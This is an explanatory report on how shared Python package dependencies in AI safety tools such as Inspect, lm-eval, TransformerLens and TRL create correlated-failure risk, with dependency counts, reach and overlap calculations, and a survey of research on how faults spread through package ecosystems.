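# Correlated Failure Risk from Shared Python Dependencies in AI Safety Tooling

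## How a safety result comes to depend on shared packages

AI researchers usually program in Python, and most Python programs consist largely of other people's code. Developers publish this code as packages, which are reusable pieces of software, each with a name and a version number, that anyone can install. The main public repository for packages is the Python Package Index (PyPI). The tools AI safety researchers use to test, inspect and train models are themselves packages, and they depend on dozens of others, many of them general-purpose libraries for arithmetic, web requests or file handling.

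This arrangement carries a risk of correlated failure. A fault in one package can affect every tool that installs it, including tools at laboratories that have no contact with each other. Engineers call the failure of several systems from one shared cause a common-cause failure. If the fault makes a testing tool report a wrong number, rather than crash and delay its users by an afternoon, the error may influence a decision about whether to release a model.

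### From install command to published score

A researcher who wants to know how well a new model can break into computer systems needs an evaluation harness, which is software that runs tests on a model and scores its answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops one such harness, *Inspect*, with a group called Meridian Labs. *Inspect* offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

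The researcher begins by running `pip install inspect-ai` in a terminal. Pip, Python's standard installer, downloads Inspect and the packages it requires from PyPI. The researcher typically also installs a package for sending requests to the model, often the model developer's own, and puts an API key (a password tied to a paying account) in an environment variable, a named value that any program started from that terminal can read.

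An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset of test items, a "solver" that produces an answer to each item, and a scorer that grades the answers. In the hacking test from Inspect's tutorial, each item is a puzzle whose solution is a hidden string, called the flag. The model reasons, runs a command, reads the output and repeats, with up to three attempts and 30 messages. The scorer passes an answer if it contains the flag. String matching rarely works on free-text answers, so a model compares each one with a reference answer instead. In the tutorial's model-graded example, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader.

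Inspect then writes a log, which holds the input, output, target and score of every item, along with the aggregate results, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*. The researcher copies an aggregate result, say 42 percent, into a table whose readers will probably never see the log.

Nearly every step in producing a safety result relies on other people's code. Even the test items and their grading rules may come from inspect-evals, a shared package maintained by Generality Labs, a London nonprofit.

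### How the installer chooses versions

A direct dependency is a package listed in a tool's own requirements. A transitive dependency is a package that another dependency requires, and the tool's developers may never have heard of it. The packages and the "requires" links between them form a dependency graph.

The package listing for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, names 41 direct dependencies. Most come with a version range, a rule for which versions are acceptable. Four of the entries show the variety:

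| Requirement | Versions the installer may use |
|---|---|
| numpy | any |
| pydantic >=2.13.0 | 2.13.0 or later |
| click >=8.1.3, plus four exclusions written with != | 8.1.3 or later, except four named releases |
| fsspec >=2023.1.0, <=2026.6.0 | anything from the lower limit to the upper |

Ten of the 41 packages Inspect requires, including numpy, are listed without any version limits, and only fsspec has an upper limit. Any future version of the other 40 will therefore satisfy Inspect's requirements as soon as it is released.

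It will also tend to be the version people get. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Version specifiers* tells installers to prefer the latest version that meets the requirements, and pip does so. Dependency resolution is the process of finding a set of versions that are compatible with each other. The pip documentation's *Dependency Resolution* page illustrates it with three invented packages. A user requests package_coffee 0.44.1 and package_tea 4.3.0. Coffee requires package_water at 2.4.2 or later but below 3.0.0, while tea requires exactly 2.3.1. A Python environment normally holds only one version of each package, so no version of water satisfies both, and pip stops with an error. If the user requests coffee and tea without version numbers, pip finds coffee 0.44.1, tea 4.4.3 and water 2.6.1, which work together.

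The user never mentioned water. Suppose water's maintainers publish version 2.6.2 overnight, and the version ranges set by tea and coffee both allow it. A colleague who runs the same command the next morning gets 2.6.2, and the only sign of the difference is a version number in the installer's output. The harness changes too. The institute published ten releases of Inspect between 3 and 26 September 2026.

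The researcher also cannot easily see the full list of dependencies beforehand. According to *More on Dependency Resolution* in the pip documentation, pip fetches each package's requirements only when it considers that package, and it backtracks when an earlier choice proves incompatible. Requirements can also differ between operating systems or Python versions.

A tool's dependencies also vary with the optional extras the user installs. An extra is a named group of additional dependencies, requested in square brackets, that is installed along with the package's ordinary dependencies (Python Packaging User Guide, *Dependency specifiers*). EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), a harness from an open research group, has 14 direct dependencies without extras. Installing `lm_eval[hf]` adds four more, including torch (PyTorch, which does the arithmetic of neural networks) and transformers (which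 loads published models). EleutherAI removed those two from the basic installation in December 2025. Two laboratories that both use lm-eval may therefore be running rather different software, and a count of the harness's dependencies means little without a list of the extras included.

### Pins and lock files

A laboratory can keep its package versions from drifting by pinning them, which means requiring one exact version of each package with the `==` operator. The pip documentation's *Repeatable Installs* recommends pinning as protection against bugs in new releases. The command `pip freeze` writes out pins for every installed package, including transitive dependencies. The laboratory can also store a checksum for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that pip rejects any file that doesn't match. The checksum has to come from the laboratory's own records. One that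 the index supplies with the file can reveal a corrupted download but, according to the pip documentation, is not a useful guard against tampering.

A lock file records in one place the exact version of each package to install, so the installer doesn't have to choose any versions. The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* describes the standard format, which Python has had since April 2025. Its example lists cattrs 24.1.2, attrs 25.1.0, which cattrs requires, and numpy 2.2.3, with the size, upload time and checksum of each file.

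The packaging guide strongly discourages developers from pinning exact dependency versions in published packages, because this makes security fixes much harder to deploy. If Inspect required one exact version of a library and that version turned out to be unsafe, its users would have to wait for a new release of Inspect. The people who run the software should set exact pins instead. The institute does keep a lock file for Inspect, but it is for those developing the harness, and someone who runs `pip install inspect-ai` gets the version ranges. Whether a published score was produced with a fixed set of packages therefore depends on the laboratory's practices. A lock file also preserves the versions that were current when it was made, so any faulty version among them stays until somebody updates the file.

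### Three kinds of tool and the claims they support

Evaluation harnesses support claims about behavior: this model solves 42 percent of the hacking puzzles, or refuses nine in ten harmful requests.

Interpretability libraries let researchers read and change activations, the intermediate values a model computes between input and output. With nnsight, a researcher writes ordinary Python that runs in step with the model's calculation. Its introductory example sets the output of one layer of GPT-2, a small, old language model, to zero and then reads values computed later in the model. Safety researchers use such interventions to support claims about mechanism. For instance, if removing a pattern of activations stops a model from deceiving, they can argue that the pattern causes the deception.

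A training stack is the set of packages used to train or fine-tune a model. One might be built around NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, a framework for training large language models on many processors. The safety claims that depend on a training stack are about the effects of training, such as that a fine-tuning method reduces dangerous answers or that filtering the training data removed a capability. Unlike a fault in the evaluation harness, which causes a sound model to be mismeasured, a fault in the training stack changes the model itself. A working harness will then measure the changed model correctly.

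In practice the three kinds overlap. EleutherAI's harness can test Megatron-LM models without converting them. One of its extras installs SAE Lens so that a researcher can alter a model's activations during a test. SAE Lens is an interpretability library whose stated purposes include making it easier to create safe and aligned AI.

### Shared access within a process

When the researcher starts an evaluation, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own memory and permissions. Python loads the harness and every package it imports into that process. Python does not isolate them from each other, so even a small text-formatting package normally runs under the same user account as the harness, can read the same files and environment variables, including API keys, and can access the same objects in memory.

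Python libraries can work together because code in one process can change another library's objects, and interpretability work relies on this. For example, nnsight can overwrite a layer's output in a PyTorch model, and the rest of the model then computes with the new value. Code can change test scores just as easily. Inspect's documentation shows how to correct a log after finding a bug in a model grader. A few lines of Python set one item's score to 0.95, recompute the aggregates and save the file. The editing function keeps the old value and records who made the change and why. This history helps with later corrections, but if the scorer produces a wrong score, the log records it as the original.

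Inspect offers sandboxes, which are isolated environments such as Docker containers, to contain code that the model writes. The harness, its dependencies and the scorer usually run outside the sandbox, in the process that holds the API keys. A laboratory can reduce the exposure by running the grader separately or keeping the model on another machine, but some package must still carry the answers back for scoring.

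### Vulnerabilities, malicious releases and honest bugs

Three faults can reach a laboratory through its packages, and they call for different defenses.

A known vulnerability is a published weakness in legitimate code. It does harm only when an attacker finds a way to exploit it. A laboratory can look for known vulnerabilities with a tool such as pip-audit, which can scan a lock file for vulnerable versions, according to the security company Socket.

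A malicious release is a version of a legitimate package published with harmful code in it. This happened to LiteLLM, which gives programs a single interface to more than 100 model providers. The harm can begin as soon as a victim installs or runs the package. A search for known vulnerabilities will not find the release until somebody discovers it.

Ordinary bugs can cause failures without an attacker, and the UK AI Security Institute's list of fixes for Inspect contains several. One feature failed outright with newer releases of OpenAI's Python package, which users would notice at once. Other bugs were harder to notice. Inspect could drop recorded events from one task while another task was suppressing its own, and a score edit that cleared a field could later read back as though the field were unchanged. Inspect's metadata also excludes four releases of click, probably because of similar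 problems. It gives no reason, but developers seldom exclude a release that has caused no trouble.

The obvious precautions conflict, because known vulnerabilities are a reason to upgrade quickly and malicious releases are a reason to wait. Unintentional bugs may be in either the old version or the new one. A laboratory that tracks only known vulnerabilities can find none in its packages and still be exposed to malicious releases and unintentional bugs.

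### Stolen data and changed results

It also matters whether a fault steals data or changes results. A package that steals data may take API keys, unreleased model outputs or secret test questions. This can do serious harm, but the score the researcher publishes that day is still correct. Leaked test questions can make later scores unreliable if they end up in training data. A package that changes results makes the published score wrong, even if no data leaves the researcher's systems. A malicious release could do either. An honest bug is much more likely to change a result than to steal data, and if it does so without a crash or a warning, it is a silent error.

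Researchers usually check a score by having a second laboratory run the same test on the same model. If the scores match, they become more confident in the result because they assume the two laboratories would not make the same mistake. A shared package weakens that assumption. It can cause the same error in both laboratories if both have a faulty version installed when they run the test and both calculations use the faulty code. How often that happens depends partly on what share of tools install the package, how quickly new releases spread, and how many laboratories pin their versions. If many laboratories' scores all shifted in the same direction, researchers might not notice the error.

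## How much the tools share

Two laboratories that test the same model with different harnesses provide a weaker check on each other's work if those harnesses share dependencies. The harness Inspect has 41 direct dependencies and the harness lm-eval has 14, with only two packages on both lists: numpy, which does arithmetic on arrays, and typing_extensions, which helps programmers label the types of data their code handles. The two harnesses share more packages once indirect dependencies are included. Some other pairs of tools are not separate, because one installs the other.

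Measuring the overlap requires knowing which packages each tool installs and which tools each organization uses. PyPI metadata covers the packages fairly well, but there is much less public information about which tools organizations use.

### Eight tools and their lists

The counts in this section cover eight tools. Inspect, lm-eval and Lighteval, which comes from the AI company Hugging Face, are evaluation harnesses. The interpretability libraries are nnsight, SAE Lens and TransformerLens, which provides versions of language models built for studying their internals. The other two tools are used in training. TRL is a library for fine-tuning language models. vLLM runs finished models at high speed, which helps with reinforcement learning because a model must produce large numbers of answers to learn from.

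| Tool | Version | Date | Extras included | Direct dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 0.3.271 | 26 Sep 2026 | none | 41 |
| lm-eval | 0.4.12 | 11 May 2026 | none | 14 |
| Lighteval | 0.13.0 | 24 Nov 2025 | none | 28 |
| TransformerLens | 3.1.0 | listed 30 Apr 2026 | unclear | 21 |
| SAE Lens | 6.43.0 | listed 1 May 2026 | unclear | 14 |
| nnsight | 0.6.3 | 20 Mar 2026 | none | 12 |
| TRL | 1.0.0 | 30 Mar 2026 | none | 4 |
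| vLLM | 0.21.0 | 15 May 2026 | none | 69 |

The figures for *lighteval 0.13.0* (Habib, Fourrier and Wolf, 2025), *trl 1.0.0* (von Werra, 2026) and vLLM (2026) come from the projects' own package metadata. The figures for the interpretability libraries are less certain because they come from DepScope, a third-party package-tracking service.

Counting dependencies requires deciding how to treat duplicate entries and optional packages. DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026) has 22 entries, but numpy appears twice, so it lists 21 distinct packages. The two numpy entries are probably for different ranges of Python versions, as are the three in Ecosyste.ms' *transformer-lens*, which covers the much older version 1.16.0. DepScope's pages for TransformerLens and SAE Lens don't mark which entries belong to optional extras, so one or two packages in each count may be missing from an ordinary installation.

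DepScope's record for nnsight has 18 entries, six of which belong to optional extras for testing, image models and vLLM. For Inspect, DepScope's *inspect-ai* lists 105 dependencies for version 0.3.246, released in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute's metadata for version 0.3.271, released eleven weeks later, lists 41 without extras. The institute is unlikely to have removed 64 requirements in that time, so DepScope was probably counting the extras too. Shared dependencies can also be missed because of spelling. lm-eval requires "rouge-score" and Lighteval requires "rouge_score", which pip treats as the same package, but a naive comparison would count them as two.

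### Following the requirements to the end

Let D(t) be the set of packages that tool t requires directly. The transitive closure C(t) is the set of all packages that t installs, whether directly or through other packages. It can be built up in rounds:

C₁(t) = D(t)

Cₖ₊₁(t) = Cₖ(t) ∪ { every package in D(p), for each p in Cₖ(t) }

The process stops when a round adds nothing new.

TRL shows how quickly the set of dependencies can grow. It has four direct dependencies: accelerate, datasets, packaging and transformers. Accelerate is a Hugging Face library for running PyTorch code on different hardware, and datasets is a Hugging Face library for loading data. Hugging Face's *transformers 5.9.0* (2026) has nine requirements. Eight of them (huggingface-hub, numpy, PyYAML, regex, tokenizers, typer, safetensors and tqdm) are new to the set, which brings it to 12 packages.

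Two Linux distributions that repackage Python software list the requirements of accelerate and datasets. For accelerate, Gentoo (2025) lists PyTorch, psutil and several packages already in the set, which brings the total to 14. Arch Linux's *python-datasets 5.0.0-1* (2026) adds another 11, including pandas, pyarrow, requests and httpx. TRL's four direct dependencies and the packages they require therefore total 25, not counting what PyTorch, pandas and the rest require in turn.

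TRL's short dependency list is a poor guide to how much code it brings in. Its trainers are thin wrappers around the one in Transformers, so most of the code they run is in packages that TRL installs.

The closure also changes as new versions come out. Transformers was at version 5.22.2 by 6 November 2026, according to *transformers*, the release list on piwheels, a site that builds packages for the Raspberry Pi. Someone installing TRL that week would probably have received a later version than the one used in this calculation. The most reliable way to find a closure is to install the tool on a clean machine and list the installed packages. The calculations below use only the links in the lists named here, so the transitive figures are lower bounds.

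### Reach

The reach of a package is the share of a chosen set of tools that install it:

R(p) = (number of tools t with p in C(t)) / (number of tools in the set)

Replacing C(t) with D(t) gives the direct reach, which is what a reader would find by comparing the tools' own lists.

| Package | What it does | Direct reach | Direct or transitive reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| numpy | array arithmetic | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
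| PyYAML | reads configuration files | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| tqdm | progress bars | 3 of 8 | at least 7 of 8 |
| httpx | web requests | 3 of 8 | at least 7 of 8 |
| psutil | reports memory and processor use | 2 of 8 | at least 7 of 8 |
| huggingface-hub | downloads models and data | 2 of 8 | at least 7 of 8 |
| transformers | defines and loads models | 6 of 8 | at least 6 of 8 |
| torch | neural network arithmetic | 4 of 8 | at least 6 of 8 |
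| typing_extensions | type labels | 5 of 8 | at least 6 of 8 |
| datasets | loads test and training data | 5 of 8 | at least 5 of 8 |

When indirect dependencies are counted, the number of tools that rely on a package rises most for small utilities. Only Inspect and vLLM require psutil directly, but accelerate requires it too, and accelerate comes with five of the other six tools. Developers who choose accelerate to run PyTorch probably don't think about also choosing psutil, which measures memory use. The count for Transformers doesn't rise because developers who use it already know they need it and require it directly.

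When two laboratories check a result with different tools, the relevant count is the number of tool pairs that share a package, which grows faster than the number of tools that install it. Eight tools make 28 pairs. Four of the tools require torch directly, so they form 6 pairs that share it, or 21 percent. With transitive dependencies included, six tools install torch, and the count rises to at least 15 pairs, or 54 percent. For PyYAML, the count rises from 3 pairs to all 28.

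These fractions describe eight well-known tools and are not estimates for safety software in general. The sample isn't random, and some of its tools install others, which raises the counts. If we exclude Lighteval, which installs Inspect, and SAE Lens, which installs TransformerLens, numpy and PyYAML still appear in all six remaining tools and Transformers in four.

These counts use the basic version of lm-eval. With its `hf` extra, torch and Transformers would each be dependencies of at least seven of the eight tools. Inspect is the exception, since its base dependency list includes no library for running a model.

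Hugging Face describes its Transformers library as a central place for model definitions, so that training frameworks and programs for running models can all use the same definition of a given model. Two groups that load the same published model can therefore expect it to have the same structure, but they would also share any error in the definition.

Some checks also rely on Hugging Face's Transformers library. EleutherAI warns that vLLM's outputs occasionally differ from those of Transformers and provides a script for comparing the two. It treats the Transformers outputs as the reference, which is reasonable because one set has to be, but if Transformers were at fault, a researcher would wrongly blame vLLM. The two also aren't fully separate, because vLLM requires Transformers.

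Hugging Face develops Transformers, datasets, accelerate, TRL and Lighteval. Seven of the eight tools, all except Inspect, are Hugging Face packages or directly require one. A weakness in how the company reviews or publishes code could therefore affect more tools than a fault in any one of its packages, except perhaps huggingface-hub.

### When a shared package is not a shared release

Reach measures who installs a package, but users may have different versions of it. A fault introduced in a new release affects only the tools whose requirements allow that release.

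vLLM pins 16 of its 69 direct dependencies to exact versions, including torch at 2.11.0. A fault that first appeared in a later version of torch could not enter a standard installation of vLLM 0.21.0. nnsight accepts any version from 2.4.0 onward and would normally get the new one. In the table above, both count as tools that install torch.

vLLM is also selective about Transformers. It excludes every release from 5.0 to 5.4, as well as 5.5.0, but accepts later ones without an upper limit. TRL accepts anything from 4.56.2. Two users could follow these rules correctly and have versions of Transformers several months apart.

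Lighteval pins five small packages, including version 3.9.1 of nltk, a language-processing library that SAE Lens also requires. A user who installed only Lighteval would avoid a bug introduced in a later version of nltk, but would keep any bug in 3.9.1 until Lighteval's maintainers changed the pin.

A full calculation of reach would treat each release separately, which requires lock files from users as well as metadata from developers.

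### Overlap between two tools

The Jaccard overlap measures how similar two sets are. It divides the number of packages in both by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 0 if the tools share nothing and 1 if their packages are identical. Inspect and lm-eval share two of the 53 different packages on their lists (41 + 14 − 2), so the direct overlap is 2/53, or about 4 percent.

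Adding one package's requirements doubles the overlap. lm-eval requires datasets, and Arch Linux's list for datasets adds 13 packages to lm-eval's 14. Three of the 13 (fsspec, httpx and PyYAML) are also on Inspect's list. The overlap becomes 5/63, or 8 percent, which is still low. Both tools' full dependency closures are larger than the lists counted here, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

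The change is much greater where one tool requires another. Lighteval requires Inspect, and SAE Lens requires TransformerLens. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-cyber 0.1.0* (2025), an extension for hacking evaluations, has Inspect as its only dependency.

| Pair | Overlap of direct lists | Overlap after adding one package's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and lm-eval | 2/53 (4%) | 5/63 (8%), adding those of datasets |
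| Inspect and Lighteval | 5/64 (8%) | 41/64 (64%), adding those of Inspect |
| TransformerLens and SAE Lens | 3/32 (9%) | 21/32 (66%), adding those of TransformerLens |
| Inspect and Inspect Cyber | 0/42 (0%) | 41/42 (98%), adding those of Inspect |

Inspect Cyber is the extreme case. It can't run without Inspect and all of Inspect's packages, but the two tools' direct dependency lists have nothing in common because Inspect doesn't list itself as a dependency.

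Lighteval's dependence on Inspect matters more for cross-checking results. Habib and colleagues call Inspect the preferred backend for Lighteval, and the command `lighteval eval` uses it. Scores produced that way come from the same harness as Inspect's own scores, run through a different interface. A match between them is therefore not two separate pieces of evidence, although a reader might count it that way because the tools have different names and publishers. Lighteval can also run models through Accelerate, vLLM and several other backends. Inspect is still installed in those cases, although it may take no part in the calculation.

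Interpretability tools have similar layers. The nnterp library uses the same names for the internal parts of models from different developers. Dumas, in *nnterp*, describes it as built on nnsight, so repeating an nnsight finding with nnterp does not check it with an independent tool. Such chains can be long. For example, lm-eval's `sae_lens` extra installs SAE Lens, which requires TransformerLens, which requires Transformers.

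The Jaccard overlap has two weaknesses here. First, it depends heavily on the size of the lists. TRL has only four direct dependencies and vLLM has 69, so their direct overlap could not exceed 4/69, or about 6 percent, even if vLLM required everything TRL does. Second, it gives every package the same weight, although a fault in a package that calculates scores is much more likely to change a score than a fault in typing_extensions.

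lm-eval and Lighteval illustrate the problem with equal weights. They share six direct dependencies out of 36, an overlap of 17 percent, which doesn't look like much. Two of the six, sacrebleu and rouge-score, grade generated text by comparing it with reference text. A third, scikit-learn, supplies standard statistical measures. On tasks that use these packages, the two harnesses may compute the final number with the same code.

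TransformerLens requires Transformers, but Dumas writes that TransformerLens reimplements the models, whereas nnterp keeps Hugging Face's original versions. If a researcher uses a reimplemented model in TransformerLens, an error in the corresponding part of Transformers may not affect the calculation. The dependency graph shows the same link whether a tool reimplements the models or uses the originals.

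### How users divide among tools

A package that every tool installs matters wherever people work. For a fault in one tool, the consequences depend on how many people use that tool. Economists measure concentration in a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if one tool has all the users and 1/n if n tools have equal shares, so four equal tools give 0.25.

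For example, DepScope recorded weekly downloads for the three interpretability libraries at the end of April 2026, with 19,350 for TransformerLens, 18,241 for SAE Lens and 6,807 for nnsight. Their shares are 44, 41 and 15 percent, so the index is 0.38, only slightly above the minimum of 0.33 for three tools.

But an ordinary installation of SAE Lens also installs TransformerLens. If each SAE Lens download came with a TransformerLens download, only about 1,100 TransformerLens downloads came from people who wanted that library alone. A fault in TransformerLens could affect both groups, so SAE Lens users should be counted among its 19,350 downloads. Comparing that total with nnsight's 6,807 gives an index of 0.61. The assumption that every SAE Lens download came with a TransformerLens download is probably too strong, because installers often reuse files they have already downloaded. Still, accounting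 for the dependency can make a field that looked fairly evenly divided look dominated by one library.

The index also works badly when an organization uses several tools. Suppose ten laboratories all use the same two harnesses. Each harness accounts for half of all use, so the index is 0.5. The index would also be 0.5 if five laboratories used only one harness and five used only the other. But a fault in one harness would affect all ten laboratories in the first case and five in the second.

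It is better to count organizations directly. If U(o) is the set of tools that organization o uses, the organizational reach of a package is:

R_org(p) = (number of organizations with p in C(t) for at least one t in U(o)) / (number of organizations)

In a hypothetical group of three laboratories, one uses Inspect and nnsight, another uses the basic version of lm-eval along with TRL, and the third uses only Lighteval. Three of these five tools (nnsight, TRL and Lighteval) install torch, so its reach is 3 in 5. Each laboratory uses at least one of these three, so torch's organizational reach is 3 in 3. A laboratory that adds a tool keeps its existing dependencies and may gain new ones. If the first laboratory keeps its tools in separate environments, a fault in torch would threaten its interpretability work but not its Inspect scores.

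Downloads are a poor substitute for a count of organizations. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* (2026), a page of download statistics, shows 3.7 million downloads of Inspect in 30 days. That figure includes automated systems, which may download the package again each time they test a change to some other program, so one busy system could account for more downloads than every laboratory in the field. DepScope gives 3.3 million downloads in a single week for a version released in July. The periods probably differ, but the number of people running safety evaluations can hardly have changed that much between them.

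### Which organizations use which tools

An organization's own software is the clearest evidence of which tools it has adopted. The UK AI Security Institute develops Inspect and builds other packages on it. Hugging Face's harness, Lighteval, also relies on Inspect, so a government body and a company partly depend on the same harness, though each publishes its own.

Inspect also connects organizations through the tests it runs. *Evals*, the UK AI Security Institute's catalog of evaluations for Inspect, includes AgentBench, which tests models acting as agents and comes from the shared collection that Generality Labs maintains. The catalog also includes tests, such as the data-engineering tasks in ADE-Bench, that run through a package from Meridian Labs. Anyone who runs the catalog's version of a benchmark depends on Inspect, though the benchmark's creators may have no connection with it.

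The available evidence on lm-eval's use comes from its developer, EleutherAI, which writes that hundreds of papers have used the harness and that dozens of organizations use it internally, including NVIDIA, Cohere, BigScience, BigCode, Nous Research and Mosaic ML. EleutherAI also names lm-eval as the backend of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Hugging Face therefore appears as a user of both lm-eval and Inspect, and the HHI handles such overlap badly.

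This list is weaker evidence than statements from the organizations themselves. EleutherAI doesn't say when each organization used the harness, for what purpose or in which version. Some of the list is probably old, since it includes Mosaic ML, which Databricks bought in 2023. Internal use could range from one engineer comparing two small models to a test that every release must pass.

The training software TRL offers two algorithms called Direct Preference Optimization and Group Relative Policy Optimization. Its documentation mentions that Meta used the first for Llama 3 and DeepSeek used the second for its R1 model, but either laboratory may have written its own version of the published algorithm instead of using TRL.

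A fuller map would include independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to the UK institute. It would need to list the tools, versions and extras each one used for particular results. Reporting only that an evaluator used Inspect doesn't specify which of its more than 250 releases produced a given score, or which other packages were installed with it.

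AI laboratories mostly don't publish their internal stacks. This is a serious gap, because they run many of the tests that inform decisions about releasing their strongest models. Their internal tools might be more independent than the public ones, since a laboratory may have written its own harness or may train its models with JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. But replacing a large framework doesn't necessarily remove the small packages beneath it, and JAX itself requires numpy. Public metadata can show that such sharing is likely, but not how extensive it is.

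### What the graph leaves out

The graph includes some packages that have no effect on a result. For example, Lighteval installs torch even for a user who sends every question to a model on someone else's server. A silent error in torch would not change that user's score. Reach therefore tends to overstate exposure to silent errors, though it is a better guide to exposure to malicious releases.

The graph also misses software that a tool needs but doesn't list. EleutherAI leaves SGLang, a program for running models, out of lm-eval's metadata because one of SGLang's components has an unusual installation method, so users install it separately. For Megatron-LM, they can set an environment variable to point to a folder. Inspect's base list also omits the model developers' own packages for sending requests. A result can also depend on software on another machine. If a researcher runs Inspect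 against a model that vLLM serves on another computer, Transformers and torch help produce every answer, but neither appears in Inspect's closure.

The graph also misses compiled code, since many Python packages contain libraries written in faster languages. The standard numpy files, for instance, usually include a separate linear algebra library that isn't listed among numpy's dependencies. Compiled files can also differ by platform. The graph has only one entry for nnsight, but the project published 24 compiled files for version 0.8.4 in November 2026, covering several versions of Python on Windows, macOS and Linux. A fault in one of them could affect only the Linux users of a single Python version.

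Users of the same version of a tool can also get different dependencies, because conditions in its metadata can determine which packages are installed. Generality Labs notes that sciknoweval, an evaluation in its collection, needs the gensim package, which the collection installs only on Python 3.12 and lower.

Copied code and private changes create or break links between tools without leaving a trace on PyPI. The developers of lmms-eval, a harness for models that handle images and other media, started from a copy of lm-eval. A bug in the copied code could survive in both projects although neither requires the other. Conversely, an organization may install an altered version of a public package. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's software list, *python packages*, includes a copy of TransformerLens installed from a local folder instead of from PyPI. That copy may be identical to the public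 version or contain unpublished changes. The same list has torch 2.6.0, while vLLM requires 2.11.0.

The largest gap may be the versions people actually run. According to pepy.tech, the most downloaded version of Inspect over the latest quarter was 0.3.207, with 6.2 percent of downloads. Version 0.3.259 came next with 4.1 percent, and versions outside the top eight accounted for 79.4 percent. The HHI across versions is below 0.02, which is very low. Inspect's users therefore appear to be spread over many releases, although automated downloads distort these shares too.

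That spread of versions would limit the damage from a single bad release, since most installations would have a different version. It would do little against a bug that had been in the code for months, because dozens of versions could contain it.

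## How faults spread through package ecosystems

A bad version of a package can harm only the tools that install that package. It usually harms only some of them, because several things have to happen before a mistake in a package causes a problem in another program. Security researchers have measured most of these steps for known vulnerabilities, and their counts can differ more than eightyfold depending on the step at which they stop.

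### From a faulty version to an affected tool

Suppose the new version 2.6.2 of package_water, from the pip documentation's invented example, contains a fault. package_coffee's version range allows 2.6.2, so a user who then installs package_coffee gets it. The fault affects that user only if package_coffee runs the faulty part of package_water. Once someone notices the fault, the maintainers release 2.6.3, and new users get the fixed version. People who already have 2.6.2, or a lock file that names it, keep it until they upgrade.

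For N installations of tools that depend on a package, directly or transitively, a rough count of the ones affected at a given moment is:

affected = N × a × s × c

Here, *a* is the share of installations whose version requirements allow a faulty version, *s* is the share of those that have one installed, and *c* is the share of that last group that runs the faulty code. How long *s* stays above zero depends on when the fix is released and how quickly users adopt it.

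An invented example shows how much the later factors matter. Suppose 1,000 people install such tools today, and 400 of them have requirements that allow a version with an old vulnerability. If pip installs a newer version for 360 of those 400, and 8 percent of the remaining 40 run the vulnerable code, about three people are affected. If the faulty version is instead a malicious release that came out this morning and runs as soon as a program loads it, all 400 people get it and run it.

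### How many packages depend on one

Much of the early evidence on how faults spread comes from npm, the package registry for JavaScript. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) built a dependency graph of 676,539 npm packages from metadata up to April 2018. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011, but installing it brought in about 80 other packages. The paper calls these "implicitly trusted" packages because anyone who installs the first package has to rely on them too. Installing the average package also meant trusting about 40 maintainers, the accounts with the right to publish new versions.

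An average npm package reached about 230 others. The top five each reached between 134,774 and 166,086, or 20 to 25 percent of the registry. Control was even more concentrated, since the packages of 20 maintainers together reached more than half of npm. One person often maintains many packages, so a count of packages can understate how much depends on a single account.

*Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2023) studied the packages that depend on PyTorch or on TensorFlow, Google's older neural network framework. It used the metadata of 354,636 PyPI packages as of November 2021. An algorithm that groups densely linked packages found 100 clusters around PyTorch and 131 around TensorFlow. Most clusters had a simple shape, but the more complex, branching ones held 92.9 percent of the packages in the PyTorch network and 70.7 percent in the TensorFlow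 network. Gao and colleagues conclude that a few packages bring most of the others into each network. A fault in one of those intermediate packages could therefore spread widely even if the framework beneath it were sound.

The result depends on what counts as a link. In 2022, Tan and colleagues mapped the same two frameworks using import statements in code repositories. Gao and colleagues checked 100 packages from that map and found 27 whose repositories imported something the published package did not require. These mismatches arose because repositories also contain files, such as tests and examples, that developers may leave out of the release.

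Packages also drop dependencies. Those that dropped PyTorch most often did so to simplify what they offered and shrink the installation, while those that dropped TensorFlow mostly had trouble with incompatible versions. EleutherAI's decision to remove torch from the basic installation of lm-eval fits the PyTorch pattern, and it reduced the number of users a fault in torch could reach.

*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie et al., 2025) gives the most detailed map of language-model software, covering 13,486 packages on PyPI and npm, 28,704 links and 180 known vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the paper counts the downstream packages in each layer. The average was 8.3 in the first layer, 142.1 in the second and 237.8 in the third, then fell in later layers. The median in the second layer was only 5, so a few vulnerabilities in very popular packages raise the averages.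 One of these, in versions of transformers before 4.36.0, had 1,336 packages downstream.

That figure is an estimate of N, and the other three factors still apply. Hu and colleagues warn that a project with a vulnerable package in its dependency tree may never call the vulnerable function.

### Versions that a package requires or permits

*PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) examined how many PyPI packages require or allow a dependency version with a known vulnerability. It used pip to work out the dependencies of 616,266 packages without installing them. Pip failed on 237,693, for reasons including circular dependencies, missing packages and the wrong version of Python. The researchers compared the dependencies of the remaining 378,573 with a hand-picked list of 67 vulnerabilities.

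They distinguish two kinds of exposure. Let S be the set of versions of a dependency that a package's requirements allow, and V the set of versions known to be vulnerable:

Guaranteed exposure: S ⊆ V

Potential exposure: S ∩ V ≠ ∅ and S ⊄ V

A package has a guaranteed exposure when every version of a dependency that it allows is vulnerable, so any successful installation includes a vulnerable version. It has a potential exposure when it allows both vulnerable and safe versions. Mahon and colleagues found guaranteed exposures in 4,655 packages (1.2 percent) and potential exposures in another 141,044 (37 percent).

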